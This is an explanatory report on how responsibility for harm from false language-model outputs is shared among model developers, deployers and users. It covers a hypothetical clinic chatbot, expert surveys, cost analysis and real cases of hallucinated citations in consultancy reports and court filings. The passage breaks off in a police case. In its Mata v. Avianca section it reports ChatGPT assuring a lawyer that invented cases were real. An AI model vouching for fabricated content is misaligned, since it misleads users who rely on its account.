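# Developers' Responsibility for AI Outputs Taken at Face Value: Guardrails, Evaluation and Disclosure

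## The people involved and the argument in four parts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models. Many more organisations build those models into products such as a bank's help desk, a legal research tool or a system that drafts doctors' notes. The people who read the text usually had no part in training the model or building the product. Some of the text is false, and people sometimes act on it and are harmed or harm someone else.

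People disagree about who should answer for that harm. Some argue that much of it comes less from the model than from the companies and professionals who act on its outputs without context, checks or limits. They propose technical limits, better testing, fuller information and rules that keep up with the technology. Others hold the companies that train the models mainly responsible, because they know the models best and can correct a fault once for everybody.

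### A clinic's chatbot

In an invented case, a skin clinic employs Dr Lindqvist, a general practitioner who has taken a short course in laser treatment. The clinic buys a chatbot for its website from a small software firm, which builds it on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI company. One evening a visitor asks whether Dr Lindqvist is a dermatologist. The chatbot describes her as a board-certified dermatologist with many years of experience and offers an appointment. Nobody at the three companies wrote or wanted that answer. The visitor books, and Dr Lindqvist uses a laser to remove a mole that a dermatologist would have sent for biopsy.

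The AI company is the model developer. The software firm and the clinic are both deployers, since each helped turn the model into a service and decide what it may answer. The visitor is the end user. Chains with more than one deployer are common, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes several deployers working in sequence or in parallel. It also adds a "recipient", who experiences the result without helping to produce it. If the visitor had been asking on behalf of her father, he would have been the recipient.

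| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI company (model developer) | How often its model invents facts in tests; nothing about this clinic | Training that favours "I don't know" over a guess; warnings to its customers |
| Software firm (deployer) | That patients would ask about staff; which documents the bot could search | The bot's instructions and filters; a check of replies against the staff page |
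| Clinic (deployer) | Dr Lindqvist's real qualifications; that patients choose doctors by them | Trial questions about its own staff; a ban on the topic; a link to the staff page |
| Visitor (end user) | The text on the screen; perhaps that chatbots make mistakes | A look at the staff page or the public register of doctors |

Nobody in the table had both the relevant fact and every means of using it. The clinic knew the truth about Dr Lindqvist but may never have seen the bot's instructions, while the AI company knew its model's weaknesses but had never heard of the clinic. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh likewise use a customer-service chatbot to argue that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Testing the model alone therefore misses whatever the software firm added, and testing the finished bot can catch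 the false answer without revealing which component caused it.

The distance between training a model and the harm it contributes to is fairly new. A firm that built a credit-scoring tool, for example, often worked with the client who would use it, so both could foresee what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that developers of general-purpose models work much further from the eventual harm, and that roles are harder to tell apart.

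Distance does not by itself excuse anyone. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that a company may not choose the words a particular user sees, but it does choose the process that generates them. It also shifts responsibility towards the deployer when the deployer's design removes a protection. In its example, the designer of a chat interface cut the memory between turns, so nothing connects a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and local gun stores. The parties' own accounts of who could have acted also call for some caution. *Responsibility for AI* (2026), NUS's record of a roundtable, notes that developers may seek to limit their liability for how others use a model, and that deployers want to minimise responsibility for factors beyond their control.

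### Two meanings of "developer"

In everyday speech, both the AI company and the software firm are "developers", so a demand that developers answer for false outputs could apply to either. Official terms do not settle the ambiguity. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, calls a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) a "downstream developer". The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". Under the definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The software firm would then be a provider and the clinic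 a deployer. The clinic would also be a provider if it commissioned the bot and launched it under its own name.

The same confusion appears in data on AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, sets aside the incident databases' own "developer" and "deployer" fields in its coding rules because those fields follow different definitions.

From here on, *model developer* means the organisation that trains a general-purpose model and releases it. *Deployer* means the organisation or person that builds a model into a product, service or decision and chooses what its outputs may do, including application developers such as the software firm. *End user* means the person who reads or receives the output. One person can fill two roles. A solicitor who asks a chatbot for precedents is an end user while reading the reply, and becomes a deployer when they decide the reply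 may go into a court filing.

### Generated text and looked-up records

The bot's false answer came from a language model, which contains no register of doctors. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the process repeats. Texts about doctors at skin clinics often mention board certification, so a sentence about Dr Lindqvist can easily do the same. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain to life scientists that the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content, with equal fluency and no reliable signal to tell them apart. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a *hallucination*.

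Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, re-analysed a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% correctly said it predicts the next words. Regular users did no better, at 44% and 27%. Someone who thinks the chatbot uses a database has a sensible reason to believe its answer about Dr Lindqvist.

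Credentials are a weak spot. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. None of the three systems had searched the web. The same researchers, some of them at OpenAI, give a mathematical reason in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can double as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

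error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. δ should be small after the first stage of training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is also small. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, so misjudgements are frequent and the minimum error rate is well above zero. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. Capital cities appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong. The certificates of a doctor in a small clinic are more like birthdays, which the training text may mention only once.

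The bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, on text prediction. Later training reduces the errors, but most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps rewarding guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can *abstain*, or decline to answer when its confidence is too low. This weakens the case for placing all the responsibility downstream of the developer, since how readily a model abstains depends partly on how the developer trains and scores it.

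Most current chatbots can search documents, and the clinic's bot could have searched the staff page. Searching helps, but a model can misread what it finds. Sharpton and colleagues say such tools move the checking problem elsewhere.

Readers also can't judge accuracy from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length added no accuracy. Asking the model how sure it is is also a poor guide. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 models with their internal probabilities. The average correlation across classification tasks was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a hard ten-option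 test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to those models. Zhang and colleagues' advice to test stated confidence on fresh examples before it controls any decision still seems sound.

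### Reliance and its limits

*Taking an output at face value* means acting on it or passing it on without checking it or asking whether the model is fit for that question. The visitor did this, and would have done so even if the answer had been true. *Overreliance* is narrower and means accepting a wrong output or delegating a task the system should not have been given. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour and is usually unintentional.

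*Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good of somebody or something. People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. A receptionist who thinks little of the bot may still paste its answer into a letter at the end of a long shift, which is overreliance with hardly any trust. A patient who thinks highly of the bot may look the doctor up anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time and reduce their workload, so a campaign to make people more sceptical could lower their trust without much changing their behaviour. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, is one common explanation for overreliance. It could explain why the visitor relied on the bot when the staff page was one click away.

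The false credential was an *unintended output*, meaning one that arose in ordinary use and that neither the developer nor the deployer wanted. The term excludes text that a fraudster gets a model to produce, because that raises different questions about blame.

A *guardrail* is a technical or procedural limit that blocks, checks, narrows or escalates a model's outputs. The software firm might have barred questions about qualifications or passed them to the front desk. It might also have run a *grounding check*, which tests whether the documents behind a reply support it. An *evaluation protocol* is a written procedure that sets out what to test, on which cases, by whom, against what pass mark, and when to repeat the test. The clinic's protocol could be as simple as fifty questions about staff and prices. The practice manager would mark the answers before launch and after every change of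 model, and a single false credential would count as a fail. *Disclosure* is information for deployers, users or the public about what a system is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. NTIA wants model developers to tell deployers the intended uses, and deployers to report back what happened in practice.

### The four claims

The argument that responsibility lies mainly with those who act on outputs combines four claims, and a person could accept some and reject others.

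1. Many harms begin when someone acts on an output without context or bounds.
2. Deployers could often have prevented those harms.
3. Guardrails, evaluation and disclosure would reduce them.
4. Accountability can keep pace with deployment.

Incident records are the most direct evidence on claim 1, because a good entry describes who did what and in what order. They contain only what somebody noticed and reported, so they can show that such harms happen but not how often use goes wrong. Controlled experiments, in which researchers deliberately give people wrong advice, show how readily people accept it, and field studies show whether professionals check outputs under ordinary time pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence on language models is still thin and that the known harms are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. Claim 1 would be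 weakened if most recorded harms involved no reliance on outputs, as when a model leaks private data.

Data cannot settle part of claim 1. The visitor would not have been harmed if the answer had been true or if someone had checked it, so the false answer and the failure to check it were both necessary causes. Saying that the harm "began" with the unchecked act singles out one of them, and only a conceptual argument about who owed what to whom can justify that choice.

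Claim 2 concerns what would have happened otherwise, so it needs evidence that the deployer could have foreseen the danger and had a remedy that would have worked. Court rulings help because judges have to make findings about control. In a May 2026 case, according to the judgment published by the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a clinic stopped its chatbot from giving false specialist titles by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. A repair after the event shows that a remedy existed, but it is weaker evidence that the deployer could have foreseen the danger. However, if model tests find the same error in many carefully built products on one model, the model is probably the better place to fix it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, are already better addressed in the model. It also warns that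 software providers have at times pushed risk management onto end users who lacked practical control.

The useful evidence for claim 3 is a comparison of the same system with and without the remedy, and it has to include the remedy's drawbacks. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Experiments and model tests can measure such trade-offs for guardrails, and field studies can show whether staff keep using them. Audits of disclosure are weaker evidence here because they show what companies publish, but not whether any clinic manager read it or acted on it.

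Claim 4 is about time, so its evidence is mostly dates: when a use became widespread, when a duty to test or report took effect, and when a court first ruled on it. Legislation shows what the rules require, and disclosure audits and incident reports show whether companies comply. A single ruling proves that existing law can apply to a false chatbot answer, but it cannot show how many people with the same complaint never went to court, or how many never learned that the answer was false.

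## Arguments and expert opinion on who should bear responsibility

### The case for the deployer

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model is that safety depends on context the model may not have. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use the example of phishing emails, which lead readers to a harmful web page. Such an email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link, as many marketing emails do. The linked page makes the email malicious, but the model drafting the email never receives that page, so a developer could rule out phishing inside the model only by making it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most safety questions make sense only in a specified context. They want the main defences against misuse to be where people use the outputs, which for phishing means email scanners and address blocklists.

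*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. Work on the most advanced AI models typically considers dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. By the traditional standard, somebody has to assess the skin clinic's chatbot for its use at that clinic, where a wrong answer about Dr Lindqvist's training can do a visitor far more harm than a wrong answer about parking.

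The context argument applies only partly to false answers. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and add that studying models makes sense for those harms. A phishing email is ordinary text put to harmful use, but in the clinic's case, the statement that Dr Lindqvist is a board-certified dermatologist is false in any context. The model could have abstained without knowing anything about the clinic, though context determined how much damage the false statement did. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some remedies belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

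Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, hold the deployer responsible regardless of what information the model had. They regard an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, much as an employee acts for a firm. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in them, and a contract signed by its representative binds it. If the same rule did not apply to software, companies could avoid liability by replacing staff with chatbots. They acknowledge that liability may make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and they are content with that outcome.

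This rule would be good for the clinic's visitor, because she dealt with the clinic and would not have to work out which of three companies caused the error. But the comparison with employment shows only who should be liable to her. An employer who pays for damage from a faulty tool may still try to recover the money from the toolmaker, and the clinic could have a similar claim against the software firm or the AI company. In Schneier and Sanders's main example, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. That case does not test this point, because Google both trains the model and runs the search page.

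### The case for the model developer

The model developer selects the training data, sets the model's default behaviour and influences how readily the model declines to answer. A deployer usually cannot control these things; a clinic, for example, can instruct its bot to be careful but cannot retrain the underlying model.

The developer can also test on a scale that exposes rarer faults. Suppose the bot invents a qualification in one of every hundred answers about staff. A clinic that tries fifty such questions before launch has about a 60% chance of seeing no error (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). An AI company can test its model with similar questions about thousands of doctors. If it corrects the fault, every deployer that uses the model benefits, including small firms that would never have looked for it. Otherwise, each deployer has to find the fault and pay for its own filter.

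Another argument is based on fairness. Although Narayanan and Kapoor stress context, they think developers should morally bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, because developers profit from the beneficial ones. They see no legal tool that would enforce this.

However, a central fix can be blunt. The AI company could make its model decline every question about a named person's qualifications, but that would also stop a hospital directory from answering such questions using a verified register. The company could instead train the model to answer only when a supplied document supports the answer. That would be more precise, but it would again depend on the deployer to supply the right document and keep it up to date.

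### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who should address the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated severity and responsibility only for those within their expertise, which for 111 of them included overreliance.

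The definition of responsibility had three parts:

- *obligation*: how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk;
- *capability*: how far it has the skills and resources to do so;
- *causal influence*: how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Experts combined all three into one score, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards organisations, scored equally high for most of them. Deployers received moderate to high scores for many risks. Experts assigned at most moderate responsibility to users and to people who are affected by AI but don't use it. One expert compared model developers to social media platforms, arguing that individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but the platform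 is the best place to intervene.

The panel clearly favoured placing responsibility upstream, but its reasons fit some risks better than others. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures in the model can reduce many risks at once, and that deployers would act too late or on too small a scale against dangers such as cyberattacks. Neither problem arises at the clinic, where a filter could have stopped the false title before anyone read it.

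The survey also splits false answers across two categories. Inadvertent falsehoods have their own category, while "overreliance and unsafe use" includes both emotional dependence on chatbots and reliance on them in a medical emergency. False information ranked fifth by severity and overreliance 20th, but overreliance came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may have worries that the severity scale does not capture. The scale's top level is for more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so harm that affects one patient or one court filing at a time could easily rank low and still be common. The experts did rate health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance.

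Some participants disagreed with the emphasis on developers. One, commenting on overreliance, agreed that developers have "primary" responsibility in some sense, but pointed out that firms buying their models can ignore even effective mitigations and have incentives to do so. This expert argued that firms that ignore them are responsible for the result, which seems right if a workable remedy exists and the firm knows about it. Another participant suspected that the panel had confused developers with deployers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both, and they can take some of the measures people expect of them, such as limiting access for vulnerable users, mainly as deployers. If so, part of the high score the panel gave developers reflects their responsibility as deployers.

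A third dissenter, writing about discrimination, compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would make only blunt knives. The comparison suits deliberate misuse, but an invented credential is more like a blade that comes off its handle in normal use, and people do blame the manufacturer for that.

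The single score also does not distinguish between kinds of responsibility, so a regulator and a developer can both score 5 and have quite different duties. One expert objected that a regulator is responsible for AI fraud only in the way a judge is responsible for crime, which is to hold others to account. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. They also describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not resolve it.

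Among panel members who gave a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis. The ratings are best read as a well-informed group's view of who ought to act. They are weak evidence on whether developers or deployers could have prevented more false answers, because the survey did not ask which remedies work.

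### How responsibility goes missing

Even when people agree on a ranking, each party may blame another after an accident. In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in computing, in which many people contribute to a system and no single contribution may seem sufficient for blame. At the clinic, the AI company trained the model, the software firm wrote the bot's instructions and a manager approved the launch. One Delphi participant described a similar chain, in which many developers switch on their cloud provider's bias detection and trust that it works. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", where nobody ends up holding the responsibility they all share.

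But responsibility does not have to shrink as more people share it. If a mechanic and a pilot both skip a safety check, neither can use the other's failure as an excuse. Saeri and colleagues note that having several responsible parties can also provide layers of protection. The clinic's three companies would have had such layers if they had agreed before launch who would check the bot's answers about staff.

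A *responsibility gap* is a deeper problem, because in that case nobody seems to deserve blame at all. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does. It then seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. (MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, uses the same phrase for something else, the mismatch between the people exposed to a risk and those responsible for addressing it.)

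In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Alexandra Frye lists the usual conditions for moral responsibility as control over the cause, relevant knowledge and reasonable alternatives. She thinks companies using AI probably meet them. A deployer typically controls the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, and decides when a problem goes to a human. Ignorance is a poor excuse because chatbots are widely known to fabricate. The software firm could not have predicted the sentence about Dr Lindqvist, but it could have predicted that the bot would eventually invent something about the staff. Where nobody could have foreseen a harm, Frye thinks companies still have duties to put it right, explain what happened and compensate people fairly. Her argument assigns responsibility for most false answers that might otherwise seem to be nobody's fault. It does not favour either the developer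 or the deployer, since the AI company knew at least as much about fabrication as its customers did.

Blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who has little real control over an automated system but may take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. For example, a nurse might have twenty seconds to approve each AI-drafted message to a patient. If a wrong dose gets through, the log shows that the nurse approved the message but not how little time the nurse had.

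Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, likewise reject token human approval as a form of oversight. They want accountable people to have the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes or suspend a system. The same conditions limit how far Elish's idea can excuse anyone. A solicitor with a case database and a week before the deadline can look up every precedent a chatbot supplies, so calling that solicitor a crumple zone would excuse a failure to check.

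Companies can also create this confusion deliberately. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term *agency laundering* for obscuring one's own responsibility by handing a task to a technology and letting it appear to have made the decision. Air Canada tried a crude version when it argued, unsuccessfully, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Frye describes a subtler version involving SafeRent, a tenant-screening tool whose maker said it only made recommendations and should not be held responsible for the final decision.

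Companies can argue in their defence that delegation is normal and often sensible. The charge of laundering responsibility applies only where a company uses the system to avoid an explanation it owes. It does not apply to a clinic that lets a bot give out its opening hours, and a clinic that names the manager who approved the bot and compensates patients for its mistakes has delegated openly. But a company cannot excuse itself by saying that perfection is impossible. Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies no guardrail can block every forbidden output and still pass every permitted one, and they argue that this relieves nobody of responsibility.

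### The least-cost-avoider test

Responsibility can be assigned on the basis of cost as well as blame. The *least-cost-avoider* principle, from the economic analysis of law, places liability for a harm, such as one caused by a false answer, on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost.

A deployer's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year and causes 10,000 euros of harm. The deployer can prevent 60% of that harm by limiting the bot to certain topics, which costs 1,000 euros a year. The model developer can prevent 20% of the harm at each of the thousand deployers of this size that use its model by improving the model, which costs 200,000 euros a year, or 200 euros per deployer.

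Either measure is worthwhile on its own. Limiting topics costs 1,000 euros and prevents 6,000 euros of harm, while the upstream fix costs 200 euros and prevents 2,000 euros of harm. The upstream fix prevents more harm per euro spent (10 euros, against 6 for limiting topics), so someone who applied the test hastily would make only the developer liable. That would leave 8,000 euros of harm at every deployer.

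The combined effect of the two measures depends on how much they overlap. After the deployer limits the topics, 4,000 euros of harm remain. If the upstream fix removes 20% of that, it prevents another 800 euros of harm and costs 200 euros.

| Measures taken | Harm left per deployer | Cost of prevention | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| Upstream fix only | €8,000 | €200 | €8,200 |
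| Topic limits only | €4,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Both | €3,200 | €1,200 | €4,400 |

Both measures are worth taking, but a rule that makes one party pay for all the harm may not produce both. If only deployers pay, each will limit topics, but none will spend 200,000 euros on improving the model to save 800. They would have to pool their money or bargain with the developer. If only the developer pays, it will improve the model, but deployers will have no financial reason to limit topics unless their contracts require it. Across the thousand deployers, the total cost is 5 million euros a year when only deployers act, 8.2 million when only the developer acts and 4.4 million when both do. On these figures, making only deployers pay comes much closer to the lowest total than making only the developer pay, but it still wastes 600,000 euros a year. A better rule would make each party responsible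 for the measure it controls.

The result depends on the assumptions. If fewer than 250 deployers shared the cost, the upstream fix would not pay for itself once they had all limited their topics. It would also add nothing if it corrected only answers on topics that the deployers had already barred. Limiting topics also means that the bot will refuse some questions it would have answered correctly. If those lost answers were worth more than 3,800 euros a year to a deployer's customers, the upstream fix alone would be the better choice.

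The two percentages matter most. If the upstream fix prevented 60% of the harm and topic limits only 20%, adding topic limits after the fix would cost 1,000 euros and save 800, so only the developer should act.

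## Incident records and documented cases

The cost example used invented percentages, and estimating real ones would have to start from records of what has gone wrong. Researchers often consult the AI Incident Database, a public collection that its editors build mainly from news reports. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to count incidents that involved overreliance.

### Counting overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with identical instructions. An incident counted as overreliance if people had trusted a system without adequate checking or supervision. The instructions excluded plain system errors, most privacy and bias problems, and deliberate misuse such as deepfake scams. All three models had to agree before an incident received the label, and they agreed on 147 (11%).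 Overreliance incidents increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but so did incidents in general. The researchers describe overreliance as a "sustained share" of the total, so there is little sign that it is growing faster than other kinds of failure.

One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels matched on 78 of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. Ibrahim and colleagues call this agreement moderate, good enough to describe trends but not to compare rates between categories.

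The 11% is probably too low. The paper describes the sample as half labelled and half unlabelled incidents, but its published rates fit 37 labelled and 63 unlabelled ones. On that reading, the researcher confirmed 26 of the 37 and found 11 cases of overreliance among the 63 that the models had passed over. Scaled up to the whole database, this gives

147 × 26/37 + 1,192 × 11/63 ≈ 103 + 208 = 311

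or about 23% of all incidents. With so small a sample, chance alone could put the true share anywhere between about a sixth and a third. Requiring three models to agree keeps doubtful cases out, at the price of missing many real ones.

Even a perfect label would not show who was to blame. The definition covers every kind of AI, so it would include both an end user, such as a driver who stopped watching the road while the car steered itself, and a deployer, such as a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool and never tested it. The models also had just a short description to work from, which mentions a missing check only if an editor thought it important.

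The count mildly supports the claim that many harms begin with unchecked use. Overreliance accounts for a sixth to a third of incidents, which is many but not most. Its share of accidents is larger, because the full count also includes scams and deepfakes, which the claim was not meant to cover.

### Consultancy reports

Individual cases show more about who saw the output and what they could have checked. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found false references in reports from all the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covered two Deloitte cases, and the accountancy magazine AB described one at EY. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, investigated several of the others.

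| Report | What was wrong | Who found it | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, on welfare penalties (2025) | An invented quotation from a court judgment; academic works that do not exist | Chris Rudge, a legal researcher | Returned the final payment and reissued the report |
| Deloitte Canada, on health staffing (2025) | Made-up papers, some under real researchers' names | The *Independent*, a local news outlet | Corrected citations and stood by its recommendations |
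| EY Canada, on loyalty schemes (2025) | Up to 60% of references hallucinated | GPTZero | Withdrew the report |
| KPMG International, on AI agents (2025) | Only 5 of 45 citations accurate | GPTZero | Withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East, four reports (2024–2026) | Invented sources; real sources that did not support the claims | GPTZero | Said it was updating some citations |
| Accenture and IE University, on agriculture (2025) | Wrong or untraceable details in 15 of 89 citations | GPTZero | Promised a correction and blamed human error |

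The Australian government paid A$440,000 for a Deloitte report, according to ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»*. Deloitte's staff had used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and were the first who could have caught the report's errors. Looking up the judgment quoted in the report would have shown that the quotation was false. Deloitte's staff did not do this, and apparently neither did the department that received the report. Deloitte refunded only the last instalment, so taxpayers paid the rest.

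Deloitte said in both countries that the corrections left its findings intact. That may be true where the writers reached a point some other way and then added a citation to it. Rudge complained that the Australian report used colleagues' work like this, as "tokens of legitimacy" that nobody had read. The defence is less convincing in Canada, where the made-up papers supported cost-effectiveness analyses. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly $1.6 million for the Canadian report. It named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as an author of a paper that did not exist, and she could have done nothing to prevent it. Only three of the six other people listed as authors had ever worked with her.

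KPMG's report gave 45 citations for its case studies of organisations supposedly using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* matched 33 of the citations to a likely source. Twelve of those sources supported the case study, seven supported it partly and 14 did not support it. One source, about a Dutch telecoms company, used the word "agents" to refer to people. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG could have checked the descriptions with these organisations before publication.

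GPTZero suspects that the errors arose when an AI research tool was asked for examples, found too few, and supplied them anyway. If so, part of the fault lies in how the tool handles such requests, and its maker is the one who can change that. But this is an inference from the pattern of errors, since nobody outside KPMG has established which tool its staff used.

The PwC reports show the need to check what a source contains, as well as whether it exists. Only four of their citations met GPTZero's definition of an invented one. More often, the source was real but did not contain what the report attributed to it. One report gave China 13 million public charging points for electric cars and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure for 2024 was 3.58 million. GPTZero traced the larger number to a count of cars. Another report named four national governments as users of a PwC product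 called Citizen Pulse, but GPTZero found no evidence that any of them used it. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. The Decoder reports that PwC told the newspaper it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". The firm had published the reports to attract clients, so the people most likely to be misled were prospective customers deciding what to buy.

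The cause of the Accenture errors is still disputed. Accenture's review found "human error" and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but the firm would not explain how it knew, according to Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). The 31 citations come from three papers, two of which were not official Accenture publications. GPTZero counts a real work cited with the wrong date or author as a hallucination, but ordinary reference software makes such mistakes too. If people did make the errors, no model developer is responsible for them, but Accenture and IE University would still have published a claim about cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador based on a study of African cocoa.

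The view that deployers are responsible is relatively easy to defend in these cases. The first readers were professionals whose firms sell advice on AI, they had time to check the output, and checking it required no special skill. A model that abstained more often would have helped, but the check would have been enough without one.

### Court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an injury on a flight, the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents in early 2023. Six of the cases it supplied did not exist. A colleague signed the brief without looking them up. The airline's lawyers, who had every reason to check the citations, could not find the cases and told the court. The judge ordered copies, and Schwartz's side filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. He later testified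 that he had thought of it as a kind of search engine, just as many people in Mishra's survey data took a chatbot for a database. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Schwartz did not consult a legal database before filing, after the airline objected or after the judge's order. The first failure was ordinary overreliance, and OpenAI could have made it less likely with a clearer warning. By the time of the judge's order, the airline's lawyers had told him exactly what was wrong, and no change to the model would have excused him for not checking.

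Professionals sometimes rely on AI output that a client obtained. In an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, the High Court in London found in June 2025 that 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. The solicitor may have seen only the client's list of cases, never a chatbot's reply, but still had the same duty to look them up.

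Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material in filings. It had passed 1,000 entries by April 2026. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* mentions such a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms. The database also includes people who represent themselves. These end users have no professional training, and some cannot afford the research services that lawyers use. A judge can reasonably expect less of them, which leaves more of the responsibility with whoever offers them a chatbot for legal questions.

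Lawyers pay fines and damage their reputations, clients may have to pay for a second brief, and opponents spend hours searching for cases that do not exist.

### Police intelligence and government policy

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The intelligence behind that advice included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a parliamentary committee that the force had found the match through a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and he retired within days.

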